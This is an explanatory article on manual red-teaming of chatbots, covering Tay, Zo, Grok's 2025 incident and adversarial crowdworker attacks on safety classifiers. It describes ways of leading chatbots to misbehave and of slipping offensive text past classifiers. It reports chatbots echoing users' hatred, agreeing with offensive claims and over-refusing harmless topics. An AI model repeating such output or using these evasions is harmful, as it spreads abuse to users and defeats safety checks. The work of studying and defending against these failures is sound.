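# Manual red-teaming of chatbots, from Tay to the present

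## What it means to red-team a chatbot

Red-teaming a chatbot means testing it the way an adversary would. A person, called a red-teamer, talks to the chatbot to make it misbehave, records what worked, and passes the record to whoever measures or repairs the system. The red-teamer may be an employee, an outside expert, a volunteer or someone who does small online jobs for pay. This is manual red-teaming. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes the attacks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies that use red teams, and describes the work as still largely dependent on individual people.

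Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and the librarians' one firm rule is that it must not give away endings. A red-teamer tries to find out from it who committed the murder in a particular book. She asks outright, and it politely refuses. She then chats about the book for a few messages as though she had finished it, and mentions that she can't remember whether the gardener appears in the last chapter. The chatbot replies that he does, and that most of the chapter is his confession to the murder.

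She writes down her aim, saves the transcript, and rates how badly the chatbot failed, say 4 out of 5. A colleague labels the kind of failure as "spoiler". The whole conversation counts as one attack, and the library's chatbot is the target model. A second colleague might rate the same transcript 1 out of 5 because the reader claimed to know the ending already. Both ratings are reasonable, and nothing in the transcript shows which is right.

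### From war games to computers to AI

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. Most accounts start later. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with coining the term for assigning some of its own people to play the enemy, which during the Cold War meant the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term's formal use to the 1960s. The American exercises may well have inherited the Prussian colours, but the phrase itself looks American.

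Military red teams did more than play the enemy. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, also counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams. It considered all of these to be teams that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. One of the longest-running examples was a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit in American missile submarines. AI companies mostly adopted the practice of playing the adversary. Majumdar and colleagues regret that, in their view, these companies have narrowed red-teaming to looking for flaws in models they have already built. They think it should include asking whether a system is a good idea in the first place.

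People in computer security were red-teaming before they used the term. In the 1960s, several people could for the first time share one computer from separate terminals, so one user's program might read another's data. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US government, ran "penetration studies" of these early systems. A panel reporting to the US Air Force in October 1972 found that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get round the security controls of existing systems. The panel thought that patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile.

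Things had not improved much by about 2000, judging by *Keep telling yourself*, a press release from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Over two years, the laboratory's red team had broken into or devised successful mock attacks on 35 out of 35 information systems, sometimes after telling the owners exactly how and when it would attack. A perfect score doesn't help distinguish good systems from bad ones, but the team members didn't mind because they saw their job as keeping good data rather than keeping score.

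Microsoft set up a dedicated AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team worked at first on conventional security holes and ways of fooling older machine-learning models. Also in 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended red-teaming for AI more broadly, but left open what skills a person would need to undermine an AI system. In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Feffer and colleagues count eight mentions of red-teaming in the order and find the definition strikingly vague, because it leaves open which flaws matter, who besides the developers should take part, and what should happen to the results.

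### What the red-teamer is talking to

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts a very large body of text well. A chatbot is a program that people converse with. The chatbots of the 1960s followed rules that a programmer wrote by hand, while current ones are language models that developers have adapted for conversation.

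Much of the adapting is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to awkward questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes further by training the chatbot towards answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers use its predictions to score the chatbot's answers during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that RLHF makes a model harder, but not impossible, to subvert.

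Developers often add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a message as safe or unsafe. It can check the user's message, the chatbot's answer before the user sees it, or both. The examples and comparisons for all this training often come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers have also hired crowdworkers as red-teamers.

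No line of code in such a system contains the library's rule about endings. The rule exists only as a tendency in how the model answers, and anyone who can hold a conversation can push against it. Unlike a traditional intruder, who needs to know something about software, the red-teamer in the library needed to know how people talk about novels. Pendse and colleagues quote one red-teamer who described the work as "a strategic dance with the AI" and distinguished it from conventional hacking. In their account, the red-teamer plays a malicious user, anticipates what could go wrong, documents what does, and starts again.

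The failures also changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a conventional security hole is usually reproducible and explainable, and that its severity is straightforward to assess. A harmful answer has none of these properties. The model's output varies by chance, so a message that fails today may work tomorrow. Nobody can say with much confidence why a message worked, and whether the answer does harm depends on who reads it and where. Microsoft's team has, for example, played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. Such a conversation involves no intrusion, so the tester has to judge whether the reply was a decent thing to send to a grieving person. Microsoft has been writing guidelines for these judgments with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

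Security vocabulary fits chatbots somewhat loosely. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop where participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial testing. They also acknowledged that it has no established best practices, and what it meant to "break" a model still depended on context.

People disagree about how deep the change goes. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of security red-teaming, and that AI teams would do better work if they borrowed the older field's methods and examined the ordinary software around the model. Microsoft's experience gives this some support, since its team found a well-known kind of security flaw, caused by an outdated component, in an AI video-processing application. The argument seems right for whole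 products. It helps much less in the case of the grieving user, where the software works perfectly but the chatbot's words are the problem.

### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 10 of 40 conversations end in a spoiler, the rate is 25%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats it as the standard metric. But a person or a program has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and people disagree about that, as Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data shows.

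*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured success rate can vary greatly even when everyone agrees on the rules. If a request gets a bad answer 1% of the time, a tester who sends it once has a 1% chance of success. A tester who sends it to the same chatbot 392 times, and counts a success if at least one answer is bad, has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

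Errors in judging also distort the rate. In another of their examples, two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge tends to miss failures in the first system and to report false ones in the second, so the measured rates average 46% and 60%. A buyer comparing those figures would choose the first system, even though both fail equally often.

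Safety classifiers need different measures, because a classifier can go wrong in two directions. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe, and a classifier that flags 80, of which 60 are unsafe and 20 harmless. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

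F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The F1 score in this example is about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by flagging only the most blatant message. Accuracy is a much weaker test, because a classifier that never flagged anything would still be right about 900 of the 1,000 messages (90%), with zero recall on unsafe messages. F1 scores in this field are most informative when researchers compute them for the unsafe class, as in this example.

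### Three uses, and how they get in each other's way

People red-team chatbots to find failures nobody knew about, to measure how often a system fails, or to produce training data. Reports of red-teaming exercises often don't distinguish between these purposes. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4, and found that their goals ranged from identifying specific national-security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour in general.

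One conversation is enough for discovery. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof". The library now knows that its chatbot can leak an ending through talk about a minor character, and it can act on that without knowing how often the leak happens. The red-teamer should follow hunches and try something new once a trick has worked.

Those habits ruin a measurement. A success rate is meaningful only if the attacks represent a wider set that the tester cares about and the rules for judging them stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a measurement to a clinical trial, where nobody would compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. If the library's red-teamer had repeated her gardener trick on ten novels and got nine spoilers, she would have a 90% success rate for that trick, but would learn very little from it about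 what happens to the library's readers.

Attacks collected as training data need to be numerous, varied and carefully labelled. Failed attacks are worth keeping, since a safety classifier also needs examples of harmless replies. A developer can fine-tune the chatbot on better answers to the attacks that worked, then have the red-teamers attack it again. Microsoft ran several such rounds, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles", on its Phi-3 language models. Developers can also share their data, as Anthropic did when it published its attacks to help others test their models. But Feffer and colleagues note that classifiers for offensive replies trained on existing collections of attacks cover only the types of offence in those collections.

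The same behaviour by red-teamers can therefore be harmless in one exercise and a serious defect in another. Feffer and colleagues found that some participants working against the clock kept returning to one area of risk because it was easy to get harmful output there. This repetition is largely wasted time if the goal is to find unknown failures, and it biases any measurement of how often the chatbot fails. It might still produce useful training data if the developer wanted many examples of that one problem. An expert who spends a week on a single subtle failure makes an excellent discovery but produces only one training example and no useful estimate of the failure rate.

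### Benchmarks and real users

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so models are easy to compare. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a benchmark measures notions of harm that already exist, while red-teaming takes far more human effort but can turn up kinds of harm that nobody had written questions about. *Reality Check* (2025) draws a similar contrast between static benchmarks and red-teaming, which can simulate real-world use. The librarians could turn their red-teaming into a benchmark by running a fixed list of their best 200 attacks on every new version of the chatbot, but the list would slowly become less useful as developers trained against it.

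Unlike the other two methods, monitoring real users shows what people actually ask and how often the answers go wrong. A red-teamer is only playing a role, and her transcripts show what someone can make a chatbot do, which may be far from what it does in ordinary use. Majumdar and colleagues argue that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem, so developers need to keep monitoring afterwards. But monitoring detects a failure only after a real person has received the answer or, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, after the public has read it.

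## 2016 to 2018: Tay and the first lessons

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter (now X) on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. It wrote in the style of a teenage girl, with slang and emoji, and people could talk to it in public tweets or private messages. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more language from the people it talked to. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

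For a few hours, Tay produced banter and lame jokes. Then someone posted a link to its account on 4chan, a message board full of trolls, and encouraged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Members of 8chan, a similar board, took part too. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, more people joined in once they saw that they could get Tay to say almost anything. Tay was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, including one that called for genocide, and suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets.

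Some of the abuse targeted real people. Zoë Quinn, a game developer who was often harassed online, posted a screenshot of an insult that another user had prompted Tay to tweet. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) quotes Quinn as saying that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed.

Microsoft first blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". On 25 March Peter Lee, its head of research, published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally brought Tay back while testing it. *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports that Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop,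 talking to itself. Microsoft took it offline again.

### Dictated and undictated tweets

Users dictated many of the worst tweets by asking Tay to repeat after them. In one exchange shown by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, which replied that it didn't comment on such things. The user then dictated the remark, and Tay repeated it.

Tay also wrote some offensive tweets that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about its taste in pop music, it replied with a tweet about Taylor Swift and rape. A program can produce such sentences without understanding them. As New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains, it only has to identify "the Holocaust" as a noun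 and draw associations from the text it has been exposed to.

IEEE Spectrum concludes that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was using it unprompted. That is plausible for the Gervais tweet, but the remark about Taylor Swift might equally have come from the data Microsoft collected before launch. Outsiders can't tell, because Microsoft never disclosed whether Tay updated itself continuously, what it kept from each conversation, or how many of its tweets were repetitions. Lee admitted that a "critical oversight" had left Tay open to one specific attack, but as the BBC's *Tay* noted, he didn't say what the vulnerability was.

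Sources also disagree about where the repeating game came from. IEEE Spectrum calls it a function that Microsoft had built into Tay. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that it was a scripted rule left over from an older open-source chatbot library, and that proper quality checks would have removed it. If that is right, the most notorious part of the incident involved no machine learning.

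Some of Tay's better tweets may not have been its own either. Several users tried to teach it to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world. Tay at first seemed to go along, then began sending almost identical replies saying that Gamergate was bad and all genders were equal. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in.

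### How Microsoft had tested it

Lee wrote that his team had built "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under many conditions, specifically to make talking to it "a positive experience". There is no reason to doubt this. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and it gave safe, canned answers about some charged subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. Lee also said the team had prepared for many types of abuse.

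But a user study can't replace red-teaming. People in a user study usually chat as they normally would, and the researchers find out whether they enjoyed it. Recruiting a diverse group might show that teenagers like the jokes and their parents don't, but it doesn't supply a red-teamer, who wants the bot to fail and tries something else when it refuses, as the user in BuzzFeed's example did. Lee's phrase about a positive experience suggests that even the stress tests were mostly meant to keep the conversation pleasant.

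Microsoft had also already succeeded with a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, released in China in 2014. It had some 40 million users by the time of Lee's apology. Lee wrote that this "great experience" had led the team to wonder whether such an AI would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". BuzzFeed News adds that Microsoft had released a similar bot in Japan, also without trouble like Tay's.

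A quiet record like this is weak evidence of safety, because a vulnerable chatbot and a robust one look the same until somebody attacks them. People also used XiaoIce differently from Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a newspaper account of young Chinese people turning to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Someone confiding in a chatbot has little reason to corrupt it, while trolls on Twitter had an audience when they succeeded.

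*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) explains that XiaoIce's developers optimised it for long-term engagement, measured by the expected number of conversational turns in a session. XiaoIce averaged 23, more than other chatbots and more than conversations between humans. This measure couldn't have warned the developers about abuse, because a user who spent all afternoon trying to make the chatbot praise Hitler would have raised the score. Microsoft hasn't said whether it judged Tay the same way.

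### What people were already doing to chatbots

Researchers had been documenting abuse of chatbots for about a decade before Tay. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analysed the words in spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that had won the 2005 Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike conversation. They reduced the words to stems, so that "insults" and "insulted" counted together. About 10% of the stems were abusive, and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. In March 2006, the journalist Tony Tysome had reported similar figures from De Angeli's research and noted that Jabberwacky's developer had programmed it to avoid sexual terms.

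These figures show that people abused a chatbot, but not that they would have treated a person any better. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) summarises two other studies that made that comparison. In 2015, Hill and colleagues found that people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another human. The ratio is high partly because people swear so little at strangers, and it doesn't show how much of the swearing was hostile.

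The other study, *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor* (Lortie and Guitton, 2011), used conversations from the Loebner Prize, where judges chat by text and decide whether they are talking to a human or a machine. Lortie and Guitton looked at human participants whom the judges mistook for machines. Xu and colleagues report that people were more aggressive when they believed their human partner was a bot. Since everyone in this comparison was human, the finding helps to rule out the idea that chatbots attract abuse only because they converse badly. It doesn't quite prove that the belief caused the aggression, because a conversation that was already going badly might have made a judge both ruder and more likely to suspect a machine.

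Xu and colleagues also cite De Angeli's work for the estimate that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse. This differs from the figure of 10% of word stems, which a few very foul-mouthed users could produce by themselves. But on any of these measures, a company opening a chatbot to all of Twitter should have expected thousands of hostile messages, even without 4chan's involvement.

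### Could Microsoft have foreseen it?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Tay's failure could and should have been foreseen. Their argument concerns learning software, their term for any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays the same after release, so someone on the team can usually trace an error to the code. Software that learns from the public keeps changing in ways that depend partly on strangers, so its developers can't be confident about how it will behave.

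Miller and colleagues argue that even if the developers couldn't have anticipated this particular attack, they should have expected that Tay might behave in unforeseen ways and reduced that risk before release. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They had been warning about this kind of software since 2008, and in 2011 they wrote that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

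They make four demands of developers whose software learns from the public:

- a controlled environment for the first stage of learning, with volunteers who have agreed to take part
- better law and regulation, including something like the review boards that vet university research on people
- openness about what nobody knows about the system
- more testing, more filtering and longer lead times than for other software

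They also think that people should have monitored Tay closely during its first day, and that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. That would have required someone to approve each tweet before it went out. Tay posted 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 99 a minute on average. If a reviewer needed five seconds for each, nine people working at a time could have read every one, with some delay at busy moments, and Microsoft could surely have afforded them.

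Lee said Microsoft would do everything possible to limit technical exploits, but could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". This is true in general. Twitter users will try more things in sixteen hours than any team of testers, and some of those things will be new. Miller and colleagues can hardly disagree, since their own argument depends on learning software being unpredictable. That unpredictability also makes their fourth demand weaker than it looks, because passing the tests guarantees rather little if the software keeps changing afterward.

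Lee's claim doesn't excuse this failure. Getting a chatbot to repeat something rude must be among the first things a mischievous person would try, and a tester told to make Tay say something vile would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. If flyingpenguin is right that the game was an old scripted rule, the argument about learning software hardly applies to the dictated tweets, and the case against Microsoft is stronger because it missed an ordinary bug. A company can also make its mistakes and learn from them with a few hundred volunteers instead of in front of all of Twitter.

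Miller and colleagues make the stronger case, although their most theoretical point matters least. Microsoft needed someone to attack Tay before the public did, and it set up its AI red team two years after Tay's release.

### Zo and the "Tay effect"

In December 2016, Microsoft released a successor called Zo, designed to shut down conversations about contentious topics, including politics and religion. If a user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation, sometimes with a message such as "im better than u bye".

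Avoiding topics made Zo safer but also strange. A journalist who tested it in 2018 found that it would not engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, however friendly, but would discuss Christianity. It could still raise subjects it was meant to avoid. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, it told a reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Microsoft retired Zo in 2019.

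Zo also failed in a way that *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes from Tay's. The paper sorts the dangers of chatbots into three kinds. In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", the chatbot produces harmful content itself. In the "Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", named after a 1960s chatbot that reflected users' statements back to them, it agrees with something harmful the user has said, or responds to it badly. In the "Impostor effect", it gives unsafe advice when someone's safety depends on the answer, for example when a person on strong painkillers asks how much they can drink.

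Zo has been cited as an example of a yea-sayer, a chatbot that agrees with users' offensive remarks. When researchers told it that women exaggerate their problems at work, it agreed. A filter that checks each reply separately may well miss this, because "I agree with you!" looks harmless without the message before it.

Only some of Tay's tweets fit the category named after it. The tweets about Ricky Gervais and Taylor Swift are clear cases of the Tay effect. The dictated tweets look more like parroting, which Dinan and colleagues class under the ELIZA effect, although people who saw them on Twitter read them as Tay's own words. The distinction matters because Dinan and colleagues think that better data and modelling choices could remedy the Tay effect, while the other two effects require the chatbot to recognise a dangerous situation. They cite a 2018 experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser,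 in which chatbots trained on clean data still sometimes answered abuse with flirtation or counter-aggression.

Xu and colleagues at Facebook similarly argued that a model trained without hostile messages won't have learned how to answer them, and that one that tends to agree with people will agree with hostile people too. They concluded that any chatbot facing the public has to withstand deliberate attack, and from 2019 Facebook's researchers paid crowdworkers to supply the attacks.

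### Grok in July 2025

Nine years after Tay, a similar failure occurred on the same platform, now called X. On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly there, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please.

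xAI's apology of 12 July was more specific than Microsoft's. It blamed an update to the software around the language model that was active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first run. The update had restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok echoed extremist views from the posts around it. xAI removed the instructions and said that the underlying model had not caused the problem.

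Both bots repeated users' hatred in public, but for different reasons. Microsoft had tried to make Tay pleasant but left it open to people who wanted it to be vile. xAI's own instructions pushed Grok to give offence and to match whoever it was talking to, so users needed much less coordination. Grok also didn't have to learn from users, because the posts it was answering were already in its input. Its earlier behaviour didn't predict what it would do under the new instructions, just as XiaoIce's record in China hadn't predicted Tay's behaviour. A red-teamer who had shown the updated bot a few dozen hateful posts would very likely have caught the problem before release.

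## 2019: Crowdworkers attack a safety classifier

Three years after Tay, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook paid crowdworkers to attack a safety system, the kind of testing Tay had needed. They retrained the system on the successful attacks and then had crowdworkers attack the new version (*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, 2019).

The target model was a safety classifier that labelled people's messages as safe or offensive. A crowdworker succeeded by writing an offensive message that it labelled safe. A year later, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers try to make a chatbot misbehave instead.

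A good classifier of this kind, placed between Tay and the public, could have blocked many of the tweets that users dictated, but it would not have stopped Tay's tweet about Taylor Swift, which followed a harmless message.

### Where the method came from

Security contests usually reward people for breaking software. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest that also tested whether people could write secure software. It had three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first built software to a specification, such as a pair of programs for a cash machine and its bank. They then looked for faults in each other's work and had to prove each one with a test case that the organisers' software could check. In the last phase the builders repaired their programs, and test cases fixed by the same repair counted as a single fault.

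A security hole was worth four times as many points as an ordinary bug. Teams that found the same fault split the points, so they had a reason to look for faults the others would miss. In 2015, 116 teams took part. In that spring's contest, builders dealt with 2,252 test cases with only 375 repairs, or about six test cases per repair. Counting successful attacks would therefore have greatly overestimated the number of faults in the programs.

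*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted the contest to language. Builders supplied systems that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers took a real sentence and changed it slightly, hoping that the system would get one version right and the other wrong. "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" are both positive, but a simple system might take "mad" as a complaint. Each of the six systems failed this way on 24% to 29% of the pairs. The contest had no repair phase. The organisers found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them in future.

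In 2011, for *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had already asked crowdworkers to find web pages that would fool a hate-speech classifier. The usual alternative was to check pages at random, which is very slow when errors are rare. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. Workers could earn up to 50 cents for a page, with higher payments if the classifier had been confident in its mistake. Of the pages they submitted, 27% exposed an error, compared with 9% in a sample that the researchers had weighted towards doubtful cases.

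At first, Attenberg and colleagues accepted both kinds of classifier error. Workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find, so the researchers split the job into two tasks, one for each kind of error. Dinan and colleagues asked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, which may have made their classifier too likely to flag harmless ones.

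### Build, break, fix, repeat

Dinan and colleagues built the first classifier by fine-tuning BERT, Google's language model, on comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. People had already labelled these comments for insults, threats and other abuse, and about a tenth were offensive. On comments it hadn't seen, the classifier reached an F1 of 83 out of 100 for the offensive class, compared with 71 for a simpler model that averages the meanings of individual words.

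The crowdworkers tried to "beat the system" by writing messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. The instructions defined a message as offensive unless it was "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The researchers chose this wording to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own detailed definition. Half the time, they also gave the worker a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to get more varied messages.

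Workers could earn up to five points per round and had two tries at each point, so they could learn from a failed attempt. The points had no cash value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. Each round of collection ended with 1,000 successful attacks.

To fix the classifier, the researchers trained a new one on the Wikipedia comments and all the attacks so far. For every attack, they also added nine harmless messages from conversations between strangers about their interests. Two crowdworkers had checked that each of these messages was safe.

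In the second and third rounds, an attack counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. Including the original made little difference, since fewer than 1% of the messages in these rounds fooled the latest classifier but not the original. Retraining also served some of the same purpose as the scoring rules in Ruef's contest, because a worker who found a good trick in the first round couldn't count on it in the second.

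Dinan and colleagues also asked crowdworkers for another 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and trained "standard" models on them. They needed this comparison to tell whether the attacks were especially useful or whether any 3,000 extra examples would have worked as well.

### What the crowdworkers wrote

Beating the classifier became much harder. The average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of individual messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% and then 18%. The two measures are consistent, since an 18% chance on each try gives about a 33% chance of success in two tries, or about 1.6 points out of 5.

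The attacks also read differently from the ordinary offensive messages. Using a list of English obscenities, the researchers found profanity in 18.2% of the ordinary messages but in only 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round ones. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and 9.8% of third-round attacks. Annotators then labelled 100 ordinary messages and 100 first-round attacks without knowing which were which:

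| Feature | Ordinary messages | First-round attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

Some of this follows from the rules. The original classifier had learned from Wikipedia to associate swear words with offensive messages, so it usually flagged messages containing them, and flagged messages never entered the collection. But the workers found other ways to be offensive. One attack likened people to snakes, and another relied on the reader knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive, though neither contained a word that would be offensive by itself.

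### What retraining achieved

The researchers held back 100 attacks from each round and mixed them with 900 safe messages to make a test set. The table gives F1 for the offensive class, out of 100. The standard model is the one trained on all 3,000 ordinary messages.

| Test | Original | Standard | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
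| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| All attacks | 0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros follow from how the test was built. A message entered the third-round collection only if it had fooled both the original classifier and the one trained after round 2, so both miss every attack in the third-round test and have zero recall and F1. This doesn't mean they were useless, since the classifier trained after round 2 had flagged 81% of everything the workers tried against it in round 3, and the test contains only messages from the other 19%.

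The fairest comparison is between the standard model and the one adversarially trained after round 3, because workers hadn't selected messages for fooling either of them. Across all the attacks, the adversarially trained model scored 67.6 and the standard one 41.8. The gap was widest in the third round, where the adversarially trained model caught 50 of the 100 attacks and the standard one caught 8. Training on ordinary examples didn't prepare the standard model for people who were trying to get around it.

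Each model did better on its own kind of test, though. The standard model scored higher on ordinary offensive messages, 88.0 to 83.7. The score of 67.6 is for attacks that workers had designed to beat earlier classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the final classifier would have detected a fourth round of attacks designed to beat it.

### The cost of the repair

The workers would have scored zero points against a classifier that flagged every message. Their falling scores could therefore mean that the classifier had improved or merely that it flagged more messages overall. The Wikipedia comments help to distinguish between these explanations.

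After three rounds of repair, the classifier's recall on the Wikipedia test rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. In a batch of comments containing 1,000 offensive ones, the original classifier would flag about 955 comments (815/0.853), of which about 815 would be offensive and 140 would be false alarms. The repaired classifier would flag about 1,205 (860/0.714), of which about 860 would be offensive and 345 would be false alarms. The repaired version would therefore catch about 45 more offensive comments and raise about 205 more false alarms, or between four and five for each extra catch.

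The trade-off would be worse in ordinary use, because offensive comments are much rarer in most places than in this test. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had crowdworkers label 20,000 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and about 1% were labeled toxic. If the repaired classifier flagged harmless comments there as often as it did in the test, the 45 extra catches would come with roughly 2,250 extra false alarms, or 50 for each catch.

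Whether the extra catches justify the false alarms depends on what a false alarm does. It might delete a harmless comment on a forum, while in a chatbot it might only cause an odd change of subject. That can still become tiresome, as it did with Zo. The benefit is also uncertain, because Dinan and colleagues don't break down the extra catches into threats and mere rudeness.

The standard model had seen just as many new messages and its precision on Wikipedia was still 82.2%, so extra training by itself wasn't the cause. One likely reason is that the researchers set each classifier's cut-off to get the best F1 on its own kind of data, and a cut-off strict enough for subtle attacks will be too strict elsewhere. Another is that the attacks were full of negation and figures of speech, while the harmless examples were small talk about hobbies. The classifier saw few harmless messages that resembled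 the attacks, so it had little chance to learn the difference.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *Learning from the Worst*. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators tried to make a classifier mistake hateful text for harmless text, or the reverse, and produced about 41,000 entries. From the second round on, half of the entries were made by changing an existing entry just enough to reverse its label. For example, an annotator might turn a hateful entry into an ordinary complaint by replacing an ethnic group with "the local council".

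Vidgen and colleagues then ran their classifiers on HateCheck, a separate set of test messages. The classifier retrained on the first round, which had no twins, correctly labelled only 67% of the harmless messages, fewer than before the retraining. The final classifier correctly labelled 93% of the harmless messages and 95% of the hateful ones. The share of annotators' entries that fooled the classifier also fell, from 54.7% to 27.7%.

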